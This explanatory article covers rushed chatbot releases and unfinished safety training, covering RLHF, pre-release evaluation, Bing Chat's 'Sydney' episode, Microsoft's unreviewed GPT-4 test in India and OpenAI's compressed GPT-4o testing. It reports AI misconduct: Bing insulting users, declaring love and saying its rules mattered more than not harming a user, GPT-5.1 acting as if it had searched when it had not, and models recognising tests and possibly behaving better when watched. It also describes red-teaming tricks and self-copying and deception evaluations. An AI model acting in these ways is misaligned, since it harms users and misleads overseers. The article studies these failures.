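# Competitive release timing and unfinished safety training in AI chatbots

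## What has to be finished before a chatbot is released

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude combines a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words come next, with instructions, filters and an interface. To turn the model into a public product, a developer trains it further, tests it, and decides whether to release it. Since 2023, developers have several times released chatbots or updates without finishing this work, often within days of a rival's launch. An early example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which reached users in February 2023 before its training was complete.

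Judging whether a chatbot was released too soon requires knowing what work has to be finished first. One harmless request can illustrate most of that work: "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences."

### From predicting text to answering

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows how two models responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The first, GPT-3, had been through pretraining only, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it and acquires most of its abilities. Instead of explaining the moon landing, GPT-3 produced more requests of the same sort: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable continuation of the text, since a line like that might well come from a list, but it is useless as an answer.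 *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traced the failure to the goal of training, since predicting the next word on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Their remedy was fine-tuning, or further training of a pretrained model on chosen examples or rewards. They hired 40 contractors and began with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts. A model trained this way answers the moon-landing request. InstructGPT, the model produced by the full process, began its reply "People went to the moon".

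Imitation has limits, however. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model word by word toward particular examples, and never shows it which whole answers are worse than others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fills that gap. In teaching material on the method Lambert uses the moon-landing request again, with a candidate answer that opens "The Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969." The sentence is accurate, and few six-year-olds would follow it. A person who compares it with a simpler answer can mark the simpler one as better, and many thousands of such choices can train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the developer trains it so that

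P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A two-point lead corresponds to a preference of about 88%. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the earlier model.

InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 substantially but unevenly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers preferred its answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. When an answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It gave about a quarter fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respect, but did not improve significantly on tests of social bias. A round of fine-tuning can therefore achieve one goal while leaving most of the work on another undone.

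It also created a new problem, because a model that follows instructions well will follow harmful ones too, as OpenAI acknowledged at the time. If the parent next asks how to mix rocket propellant in the kitchen, the training described so far does little to make the model refuse. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably under pressure, such as when a user insists or a conversation runs long. Developers can also overdo safety training. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the moon landing because rockets are dangerous isn't behaving as intended either.

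Developers have since added other training stages, including one that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. This stage does little to improve an explanation of the moon landing for a child, because no program can easily check whether a child would understand it.

### Instructions, filters and tests

The developer next writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Microsoft called its version a metaprompt, and Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) gives a sample line: "communicate in the user's language of choice." A parent who asked in Spanish about the moon landing would then get an answer in Spanish. Bing also passed web search results to the model and instructed it to base its answers on them, so its explanation would include links.

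Filters, account limits and monitoring are safeguards, which are protections around a model rather than something it has learned. For its filters, Microsoft ran classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on users' messages and Bing's replies. When a classifier flagged something, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. These filters would let text about the moon landing through, but they might stop the propellant recipe even if safety training had failed.

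The next step is pre-deployment evaluation, in which a company tests a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before outsiders can use it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company did this for ChatGPT. Staff ran the candidate model on fixed sets of test prompts, which might include a few hundred requests for explanations suitable for children. Experts also talked with the model, which the company internally called "vibe checks". Safety tests covered malicious requests and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, the company also tested whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and arranged red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. For example, a red-teamer might ask for a bedtime story in which an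 astronaut reads out a recipe for rocket propellant. Finally, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

Only some of these tests could stop a launch, and those mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also had tests for deception and invented facts, but had used them more to track overall progress than to hold a model back. A developer can therefore run a test, see a poor result and still release on the planned day.

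The findings go into a system card, a published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, which some companies call a model card. OpenAI wrote these for major launches, so a routine update might not have one. The company then decides whether to release the model. Many companies now have written release criteria. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve of them and found that nine set conditions for halting a deployment and nine specified when or how often evaluations must happen. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nearly all of them would allow the release of a chatbot that insults its users or flatters them into a bad decision. A developer can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos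 Preview to selected users first in April 2026.

### Three kinds of unfinished work

Work can be missing at release in three ways. The first is *unfinished training*, which means that fine-tuning has not yet produced the behaviour the developer intends. For example, the model might answer questions about the moon well enough but turn hostile when a user contradicts it.

*Incomplete evaluation* means that the tests were too short or did not cover a fault in the model. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) concluded that a broader automated audit would have revealed the habit before release.

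*Late safeguards and documents* are those that come after a chatbot's public release, such as a filter added once users have found the gap it is meant to close, or a system card published weeks after the model.

Unfinished training affects the model itself, while incomplete evaluation limits what its developer knows about it. A company that cuts its tests short may still release a sound model by luck. Hurried testing is therefore weak evidence that a product was harmful, but good evidence of how the company weighed the risk. A late system card is even more ambiguous, because the company may have finished the tests on time and delayed only the writing.

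### Why "finished" is a judgement

Training has no natural end. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat the cycle of comparing answers and retraining indefinitely, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in commercial systems as an ongoing process in which the data, safety policies and reward models all keep changing. Continuing until the scores stop rising can be a mistake, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert explains that optimising too hard against it leads to over-optimisation, where the score improves but the answers do not.

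Tests cannot settle the question either, because nobody can try every conversation. Williams and colleagues write that ordinary evaluations cover too little, use prompts unlike those of real users, and can often be recognised as tests by the models. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, against about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when tested, its results will differ from what users encounter and may look better.

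Their alternative is to take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, let the new model write the next reply, and check the replies for faults. They compared this method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the kinds of forbidden content that both covered. When the frequency of a fault changed by half or more between models, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But the method badly underestimated the calculator habit in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the real figure was 35.2.

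Rare faults are even harder to find. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million has roughly a 10% chance of containing even one example. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). If each of them held one conversation a week, the same failure would occur about 50 times a week. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behaviour, observe how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries, and extend the trend. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method only helps with faults that somebody has already thought to define.

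A developer always releases a chatbot with some doubt remaining, so a fault does not by itself show that the release was premature. The evidence is stronger if the developer skipped a test it had thought necessary or released the chatbot despite a warning.

Developers face the same judgement with every update. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year, each with new fine-tuning. After one of them went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Even a new system prompt counts as a release, although it involves no training. OpenAI's first repair that April was to rewrite the system prompt late on a Sunday night, which softened the chatbot's behaviour before the company began the full return to the older version, a process that took about a day. A system prompt can also do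 damage just as quickly. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said that the faulty update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Microsoft said in 2023 that it updated its measurements each time Bing changed, which is about the right level of care when a few lines of text can change what hundreds of millions of people read.

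### How much the evidence can bear

Outsiders learn about these decisions from sources of very unequal quality. A company's own account is most reliable where it admits a mistake, because the company has little reason to invent one. OpenAI's statement that launching the April 2025 update was "the wrong call" can therefore be taken as fact. Such accounts are much less reliable about motives. OpenAI attributed the decision to trial users' good reactions and did not mention competitors, but that omission doesn't show whether competition played a part.

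Reporters often depend on anonymous employees. These employees may know exactly how many days a test lasted, but they may also have lost an internal argument about it, and readers can't tell whether they did. Their claims are more credible when the company confirms part of the story or a second outlet finds other sources who say the same.

The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced several sworn statements about releases. Sworn witnesses are named and can be punished for lying, but they can also have interests in the case. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had not been truthful about whether a new model needed review by the company's deployment safety board, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Shivon Zilis, a former board member,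 testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without communication to the board. She now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

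Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and that an expert witness on nonprofit boards gave his opinion of such conduct on the assumption that the lawyer would prove it. The expert did not know whether the review took place, so his opinion was not evidence that it had been skipped. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict decided the legal claims but did not settle whether each witness was right about each release.

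Lawsuit allegations that no court has tested are the weakest evidence. They can point to documents worth looking for, but a complaint gives one side's version, and repetition adds less support than it seems to. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states had coordinated, shared the same counsel and filed complaints with large identical passages, so a charge that appears word for word in all eight counts as only one allegation.

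## Bing Chat, February 2023: released before its training was finished

Microsoft began testing a search chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, later wrote on Twitter that it had been developed through gradual iterations. The first used an older model called Turing-Megatron, and the February 2023 version used "the best model OpenAI has produced to date".

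By November 2022 people in India and Indonesia were using the chatbot, and some of them complained. One wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the bot became rude after the user said that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was superior to it. When the user threatened to report it, the bot replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed". A second person, who had access from mid-December to early January, quoted a tirade that ended "You are human, and I am bot." The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* described both complaints and concluded that the company was aware of the problem.

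Microsoft had the warning, but the people deciding on the release may not have read it. According to Semafor, the customer service representative who answered the complaint on the forum did not understand it and asked whether it concerned Bing. Parakhin said in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The people deciding on the release had other reasons to expect trouble. Semafor's reporter pointed out that in 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot from Twitter in less than 24 hours, after it began posting racist abuse.

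### The February preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice, according to The Decoder's summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft was still building OpenAI's newer technology into Bing at the time. The Journal's sources said that some Microsoft employees feared ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing, while others thought Bing could benefit from seeing how the public used ChatGPT.

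Ten weeks later, on 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced the new Bing and opened a preview to people from a waitlist. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke openly about competing with Google. He told The Verge he hoped Google, which had so far kept its own chatbots from the public, would "come out and show that they can dance", and that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made it dance.

Users soon began posting conversations in which Bing was hostile. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a February 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, collected some of them. When one user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, Bing insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and added, "You have not been a good user". Bing told another user, who had published what appeared to be its instructions, "My rules are more important than not harming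 you". The post acknowledged that some screenshots might not be real, but said that their shared quirks would be hard to fake.

In the most famous conversation, which lasted two hours, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It also said he was "not happily married", according to Fortune (2023). Roose came away "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", as Mollman (2023) reported.

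Microsoft responded by limiting conversations, for a time to five exchanges per session and 50 requests a day. Parakhin called an early version of the cap "Not the best way - just the fastest." When he polled his followers, 94% of the 64 who voted wanted longer sessions.

### OpenAI's warning

In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal, citing sources, reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft early that year to move more slowly, but Microsoft went ahead with the release. According to the report, OpenAI's staff had warned that it was risky to release a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training, and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time.

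If this is accurate, Bing Chat was premature by a demanding standard, since the model's own developer had said it needed more work. But the story comes from a single report in the Journal, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* both repeat that report. The Journal's sources spoke after the chatbot had misbehaved, when OpenAI had an interest in appearing to have foreseen the problem. The warning is still believable, because the technical evidence also points to missing training.

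### Had the model received any RLHF?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed an explanation in a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He argued that Bing ran on an early GPT-4 that had external filters and supervised fine-tuning on sample dialogues, but no RLHF. The model would have learned to imitate good conversations without learning that some replies were worse than others.

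Branwen's first reason was time. ChatGPT was only about two and a half months old, and OpenAI and DeepMind had been developing methods of learning from human preferences for at least six years. He thought Microsoft could not have built the whole process for itself between ChatGPT's success and the preview. He acknowledged that Nadella had seen the new model the previous summer, but thought the resulting six months or so were also too short. He also guessed that OpenAI would not have shared its costly collection of human ratings. An engineer with a fixed deadline would choose supervised fine-tuning, which is far simpler and less likely to go wrong.

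Bing's behaviour was also consistent with unfinished training. It fell into repetitive patterns, a well-known problem in models that have only been pretrained, while ChatGPT rarely did. Its replies also had a much wider emotional range than ChatGPT's. A pretrained model can continue almost any sort of conversation found on the internet, including quarrels and declarations of love, and training it to imitate polite dialogues does not remove that ability. RLHF would have given such replies low scores and made them less likely.

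Branwen then found support in a presentation by Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the new model. She described red teaming, simulated conversations and automatic labelling of the results in some detail. On training, she said only that Microsoft was working with OpenAI "to improve the model behavior through fine-tuning", and she mentioned neither reward models nor people comparing answers. Branwen found the omission hard to explain if Microsoft had used RLHF, which would have been the most difficult part of the work.

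Bird's omission of RLHF is weaker evidence than Branwen supposed. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI used "fine-tuning" for both supervised learning and RLHF, so Bird's phrase could mean either. She was also speaking at a product launch, where she had little reason to list every training method. Branwen further argued that a model with RLHF would not have supplied Microsoft with thousands of harmful test conversations. But Bird had called these conversations "potentially harmful", and the model was simulating a hostile user in them to test Bing's reactions, so they are little evidence of how often Bing itself gave in.

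Parakhin's posts come closer to answering the question. On 1 March 2023, when someone asked how Bing's new "creative" and "precise" modes differed, he listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc." At least one version of Bing therefore used RLHF by then. Branwen inferred from this wording that earlier versions had not, which is a natural reading but not the only one.

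After OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, Microsoft confirmed part of the theory by saying that Bing had been running on an early version of that model. Branwen added a note to his comment saying that a GPT-4 without RLHF "has now been confirmed", but Microsoft had not confirmed the absence of RLHF. The Journal later reported that the model needed "more training" without specifying what kind. Branwen also raised the possibility that the model had received RLHF and that Microsoft's later supervised fine-tuning had mostly or entirely undone it. There is good evidence that Microsoft released a model with unfinished training. The February model probably had no RLHF at all, but this is an inference.

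Branwen noted from the technical paper on GPT-4, the model behind Bing Chat, that its main training had apparently finished in August 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released it. The paper repeatedly compared an "early" GPT-4 with a later one, so the model had changed during that time. Microsoft said that what the two companies learned from testing contributed to the model's development. Microsoft's preview opened only five weeks before OpenAI's release, yet Branwen believed that Bing's model came from a snapshot taken before even the main training was over. If so, a short delay might have let Microsoft replace it with a much more finished version, provided that OpenAI was willing to supply one.

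### Why long conversations exposed the gap

Most people who used the preview never saw Sydney turn hostile. Parakhin said that most conversations lasted one to three turns (a turn is a user's message and Bing's reply) and that his team had discovered the drift in longer conversations "only … recently".

With each new message, Bing sent the model the recent conversation along with its standing instructions and the search results. In the first exchange, the instructions made up much of that text. After 30 exchanges, the conversation might be longer than the instructions. A model trained to continue text tends to continue the patterns in it, so if the last ten messages are an argument, it will most likely keep arguing.

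According to Parakhin, the model also lost track of who had said what in long conversations, which made this worse. If a user wrote rude or strange things for several turns, the model would begin to predict the user's next message instead of answering it, so Bing's own replies became rude.

Branwen connected the drift with a known weakness of learning by imitation. A model that has only copied good examples has seen few examples of recovering from a bad start. One odd reply takes the conversation into unfamiliar territory, where the next reply is likely to be odder. Suppose that each turn carries a chance p of such a slip, and that the model never recovers from one. The chance that a conversation of n turns goes wrong is then

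1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance of a slip on each turn, were 1% (an invented figure), about 3% of three-turn conversations would go wrong, compared with about 40% of 50-turn conversations. The real increase may be steeper, because p grows as the conversation becomes stranger. A model that has learned through RLHF to return to a normal tone can slip as often but do much less damage, since each slip tends to stay isolated. Branwen thought ChatGPT behaved this way.

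Microsoft capped the number of turns in a conversation, which made long failures impossible but did not change the chance of failure on each turn. The cap could take effect in days, which retraining could not, because it left the model itself unchanged. It also removed much of the chatbot's usefulness for longer tasks.

Filters were poorly suited to the problem. They can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions because the dangerous content is in the text. But a declaration of love contains nothing forbidden, and whether it is inappropriate depends on who is speaking and what came before. Bird acknowledged that most AI systems have difficulty classifying long conversations.

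However, more training would not have removed every cause. Bing could read the web, where many articles about Sydney appeared within days. When a user asked about Sydney, the search engine might fetch those articles and give the model a detailed description of the character to continue. Branwen reported that by mid-February Bing was retrieving his own comments about it.

### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft did a good deal of safety work before the preview, which it describes in its own account of the new Bing. It began exploratory work on GPT-4 in late summer 2022 and red-teamed the model jointly with OpenAI. The testers used the model without added safeguards and tried to make it produce harmful answers. A second group of experts red-teamed Bing itself in several rounds, and other testers used it without hostile intent to look for ordinary shortcomings.

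The most original part was the conversation simulator. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might lead to different kinds of harmful content, and a program then played the user and talked to Bing. Microsoft used GPT-4 to judge the results. It gave the model an adapted version of the guidelines that human experts use for labelling text, and revised them until the model's labels largely agreed with people's. The company could then test thousands of conversations at a time.

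These measures make it hard to argue that Microsoft ignored safety, but they also help explain how it missed Sydney. The new measurements covered harmful content, answers unsupported by search results, and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its rules. They did not cover hostility toward ordinary users. Parakhin likewise called the problem "a genuine surprise" and explained that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual responsible-AI issues. By his account, the simulated user was also less creative than real people and "very nice by default", so it was unlikely to spend an hour provoking the chatbot as real users did.

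Microsoft also defended the waitlist as a way to learn how people used and misused the product before a wider release, and Parakhin argued that it was important to work with real users as well as in the laboratory. The company did find the drift and restrict it while access was still limited, and it was changing the product daily. But in a staged rollout, developers discover only the faults that early users provoke and the developers notice. Microsoft had already run one for Bing in India, where users had provoked the fault and complained about it three months earlier.

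For a long time it was unclear whether those complaints concerned the same model. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that its Indian tests had begun on "earlier models", which was true of 2020, but it did not specify which model people were using in November 2022.

### The safety board and the India test

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint body for such decisions, the Deployment Safety Board. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared detailed records for the board of how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial tests. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product. The paper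 named GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint process.

In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that GPT-4 had reached users in India before that review. The investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that Microsoft had quietly tested the model through Bing in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

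Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. This confirmation makes GPT-4's involvement the best-supported part of the account, since Microsoft had nothing to gain from admitting it. It also makes it more likely that the forum complaints of late 2022 concerned an early GPT-4, though no public evidence links a particular conversation to a particular model.

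It is less certain what OpenAI's leaders knew. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test, but nobody told its leaders about it at the time. These could both be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if the leaders knew the test had been proposed but not that Microsoft had gone ahead with it. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Altman may not have known about it yet.

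The known harm from the test was small: some people in India received insulting replies from a search engine. The damage to the review process was greater. A board can review a model before release only if the companies wait for its decision, and here one of the two partners had already given the public access. Microsoft's 2023 paper described reviews both before a model's first release and before its use in a product, and a live test inside Bing would seem to count as either.

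Little of the testimony from the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit bears directly on India. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, told the jury that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. She said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team, which prepared for highly capable AI. Her testimony is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, mostly in a later period. McCauley's recorded testimony is more relevant. OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and Piedmont Exedra reported her saying that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

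The deposition in which Mira Murati disputed Altman's truthfulness also concerned a deployment safety board, but it was about a different model from the one in the India story. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor from late 2023. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers considered a review unnecessary. She checked with Jason Kwon, then head of the legal department, and found that his account did not match Altman's.

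Murati then made sure that the model went through the board anyway, according to AI Directory's summary of her deposition. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Musk's lawyer that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If the New Yorker identified the model correctly, Murati's testimony describes an attempt to avoid a review, and the attempt failed because she asked a second person.

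## GPT-4o, May 2024: catastrophic-risk tests done in about a week

OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4 Turbo, before releasing it, but people dispute how thorough that review could be in the time the staff had. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024 in a live webcast hosted by Mira Murati. GPT-4o could work with text, sound, images and video, matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and cost developers half as much to use. Google was due to present new AI products at its annual developer conference the next day.

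### A week of tests

In a July 2024 Washington Post article, republished by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had set a launch date in May. Before those tests began, the company had invited employees to a party for the product. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

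A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, also spoke to the Post anonymously. He was more positive about the outcome but confirmed the schedule. In April, realising that time would be short, he agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team then held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that it would have little time for its review. The tests took a week, which he said was enough to complete them, but he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

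OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. She was defending the quality of the work, and an OpenAI representative had confirmed that the tests were done in a single week, so the short schedule is well established.

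Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), writing for Fortune in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, put the testing time at nine days, and their source described working days of more than 20 hours. Safety staff pleaded with Murati for a delay. She had sometimes granted one before earlier launches, but this time she told them the date could not move. The reporters' sources said OpenAI had chosen 13 May to draw attention away from Google's conference. OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined when it released models.

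The two accounts differ on whether the tests were complete. Fortune's reporters wrote that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified them by the launch, although the safety team had preliminarily judged the model safe to release. Both accounts could be accurate if staff had run every test but had not checked all the results.

But that week was only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes catastrophic-risk evaluations throughout the model's development, followed by "a final sweep before model launch". More than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, tested successive versions from early March to late June. Much of their work was on the voice feature, which OpenAI did not release in May. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported in July that safety tests had delayed voice until the autumn.

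That delay gave OpenAI time to fix faults. An early version of the model refused only 83% of the speaker-identification requests it should have refused, while the deployed version refused 98%. Testers also found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked, so OpenAI built a classifier to cut off any voice it had not approved. The company was therefore willing to hold back a feature whose risks were new, even though it rushed the text model, which seemed more familiar.

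OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. Two outside organisations had also tested the model by then, both after its release. METR gave it 86 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities they measured. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their overseers, thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could do so with catastrophic results. These findings suggest that the release decision was sound on those points, although OpenAI made it without them.

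The arguments continued despite the promise of more time. OpenAI released its next model, o1, on 12 September 2024. According to a source quoted by Kahn and colleagues, many teams under Murati thought it was not ready, but their managers overruled them. The staff who fine-tune models were still working on o1 after its release, when they would normally have finished. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee replied that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations" and that the company had delivered o1 safely.

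### What the tests were meant to decide

The tests came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), rules the company had adopted the previous December. GPT-4o was its first major opportunity to apply them. The framework covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely injure many people. It divides them into four categories and rates a model in each as low, medium, high or critical. The table gives shortened definitions of the two middle levels, with GPT-4o's ratings.

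| Category | "Medium" | "High" | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example twice as fast | Finds and exploits valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help | Low: solved 19% of hacking challenges at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Gives existing experts meaningful help in creating a known threat | Gives such help to people with basic training, or lets an expert develop a new threat | Low |
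| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Medium, by a narrow margin |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources | Does open-ended research that is a significant step toward AI improving itself | Low: no successes in 100 trials of copying and sustaining itself |

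A model's overall rating was the highest of its four ratings, so GPT-4o counted as medium. OpenAI rated each model before and after safeguards. The framework allowed the company to release a model only if it rated medium or below after safeguards, and to continue developing one only if it rated high or below.

No test result could stop a launch automatically. The preparedness team ran the evaluations and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he named, then decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Under the framework, leaders could also decide without the advisory group, which had no power to "filibuster". The group had less opportunity to challenge GPT-4o's results because the schedule was so short, even if every test had been run properly.

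OpenAI's framework called for safety drills at least once a year, partly to test the company's responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI faced such pressure with GPT-4o within five months of adopting the framework. The company says its staff completed the process, but they had to fit it to the launch date.

Many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, according to the Post. That was reasonable, since the model was about as capable as its predecessor on English text and code. They were dismayed because the company had treated its new protocol as an afterthought. A review is easy to shorten when everyone expects the model to pass, but the staff could not be sure of the result until they had completed it.

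### The disputed persuasion rating

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a later analysis had put GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. Kahn and colleagues independently confirmed parts of the Journal's account. Their source said a safety researcher had found after the launch that the model might deserve a "high" rating instead of "medium". OpenAI acknowledged the higher scores but attributed them to a flaw in the method of the later tests.

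OpenAI based its published rating on two sets of experiments. The first tested whether GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's political opinions more than articles by professional writers did. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the writers in 3 of 12 comparisons, enough for a narrow "medium". The second tested voice on more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races. The model's recorded voice clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips of human speakers, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as conversations with people, so OpenAI rated voice as low.

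These results are far below the framework's "high" rating, which describes someone able to change opinion across a whole country. If the published figures are sound, a small correction would not have raised the rating that far. But OpenAI has not published the later tests, so outsiders cannot judge the flaw it says it found. Such methods can go wrong. When OpenAI downgraded persuasion in its April 2025 framework, an outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the risk was difficult to evaluate before release. OpenAI also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely, but this is weak evidence because a small shift in many people's political opinions would not show up as an incident.

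Under the written rule, a "high" rating would have blocked the release if the staff had found it before 13 May and OpenAI's leaders had accepted it. The framework includes a worked example of a "high" rating for persuasion, in which the company stops the deployment, adds safeguards until the rating falls to medium, and has an outside auditor confirm the result before it releases the model. OpenAI could hardly have done all this in the few days between the tests and the webcast.

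If the tests had gone badly, the launch event would probably still have gone ahead, because OpenAI's fallback plan was to release the earlier version instead. The plan was a sensible precaution, since it let staff report a bad result without cancelling the launch. It also shows that the company was more willing to change the model than to move the launch date.

The rule was less clear about a "high" rating that emerged after release. Under the framework, OpenAI would "not continue with deployment" of a model with unresolved high risk. This could be read as requiring a withdrawal, but the framework set out no procedure for one. The rule never applied to GPT-4o because OpenAI, which was judging its own evidence, rejected the finding. OpenAI (2025), a February 2025 update on the company's voluntary commitments, still described the same limit as current.

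### What the lawsuits allege

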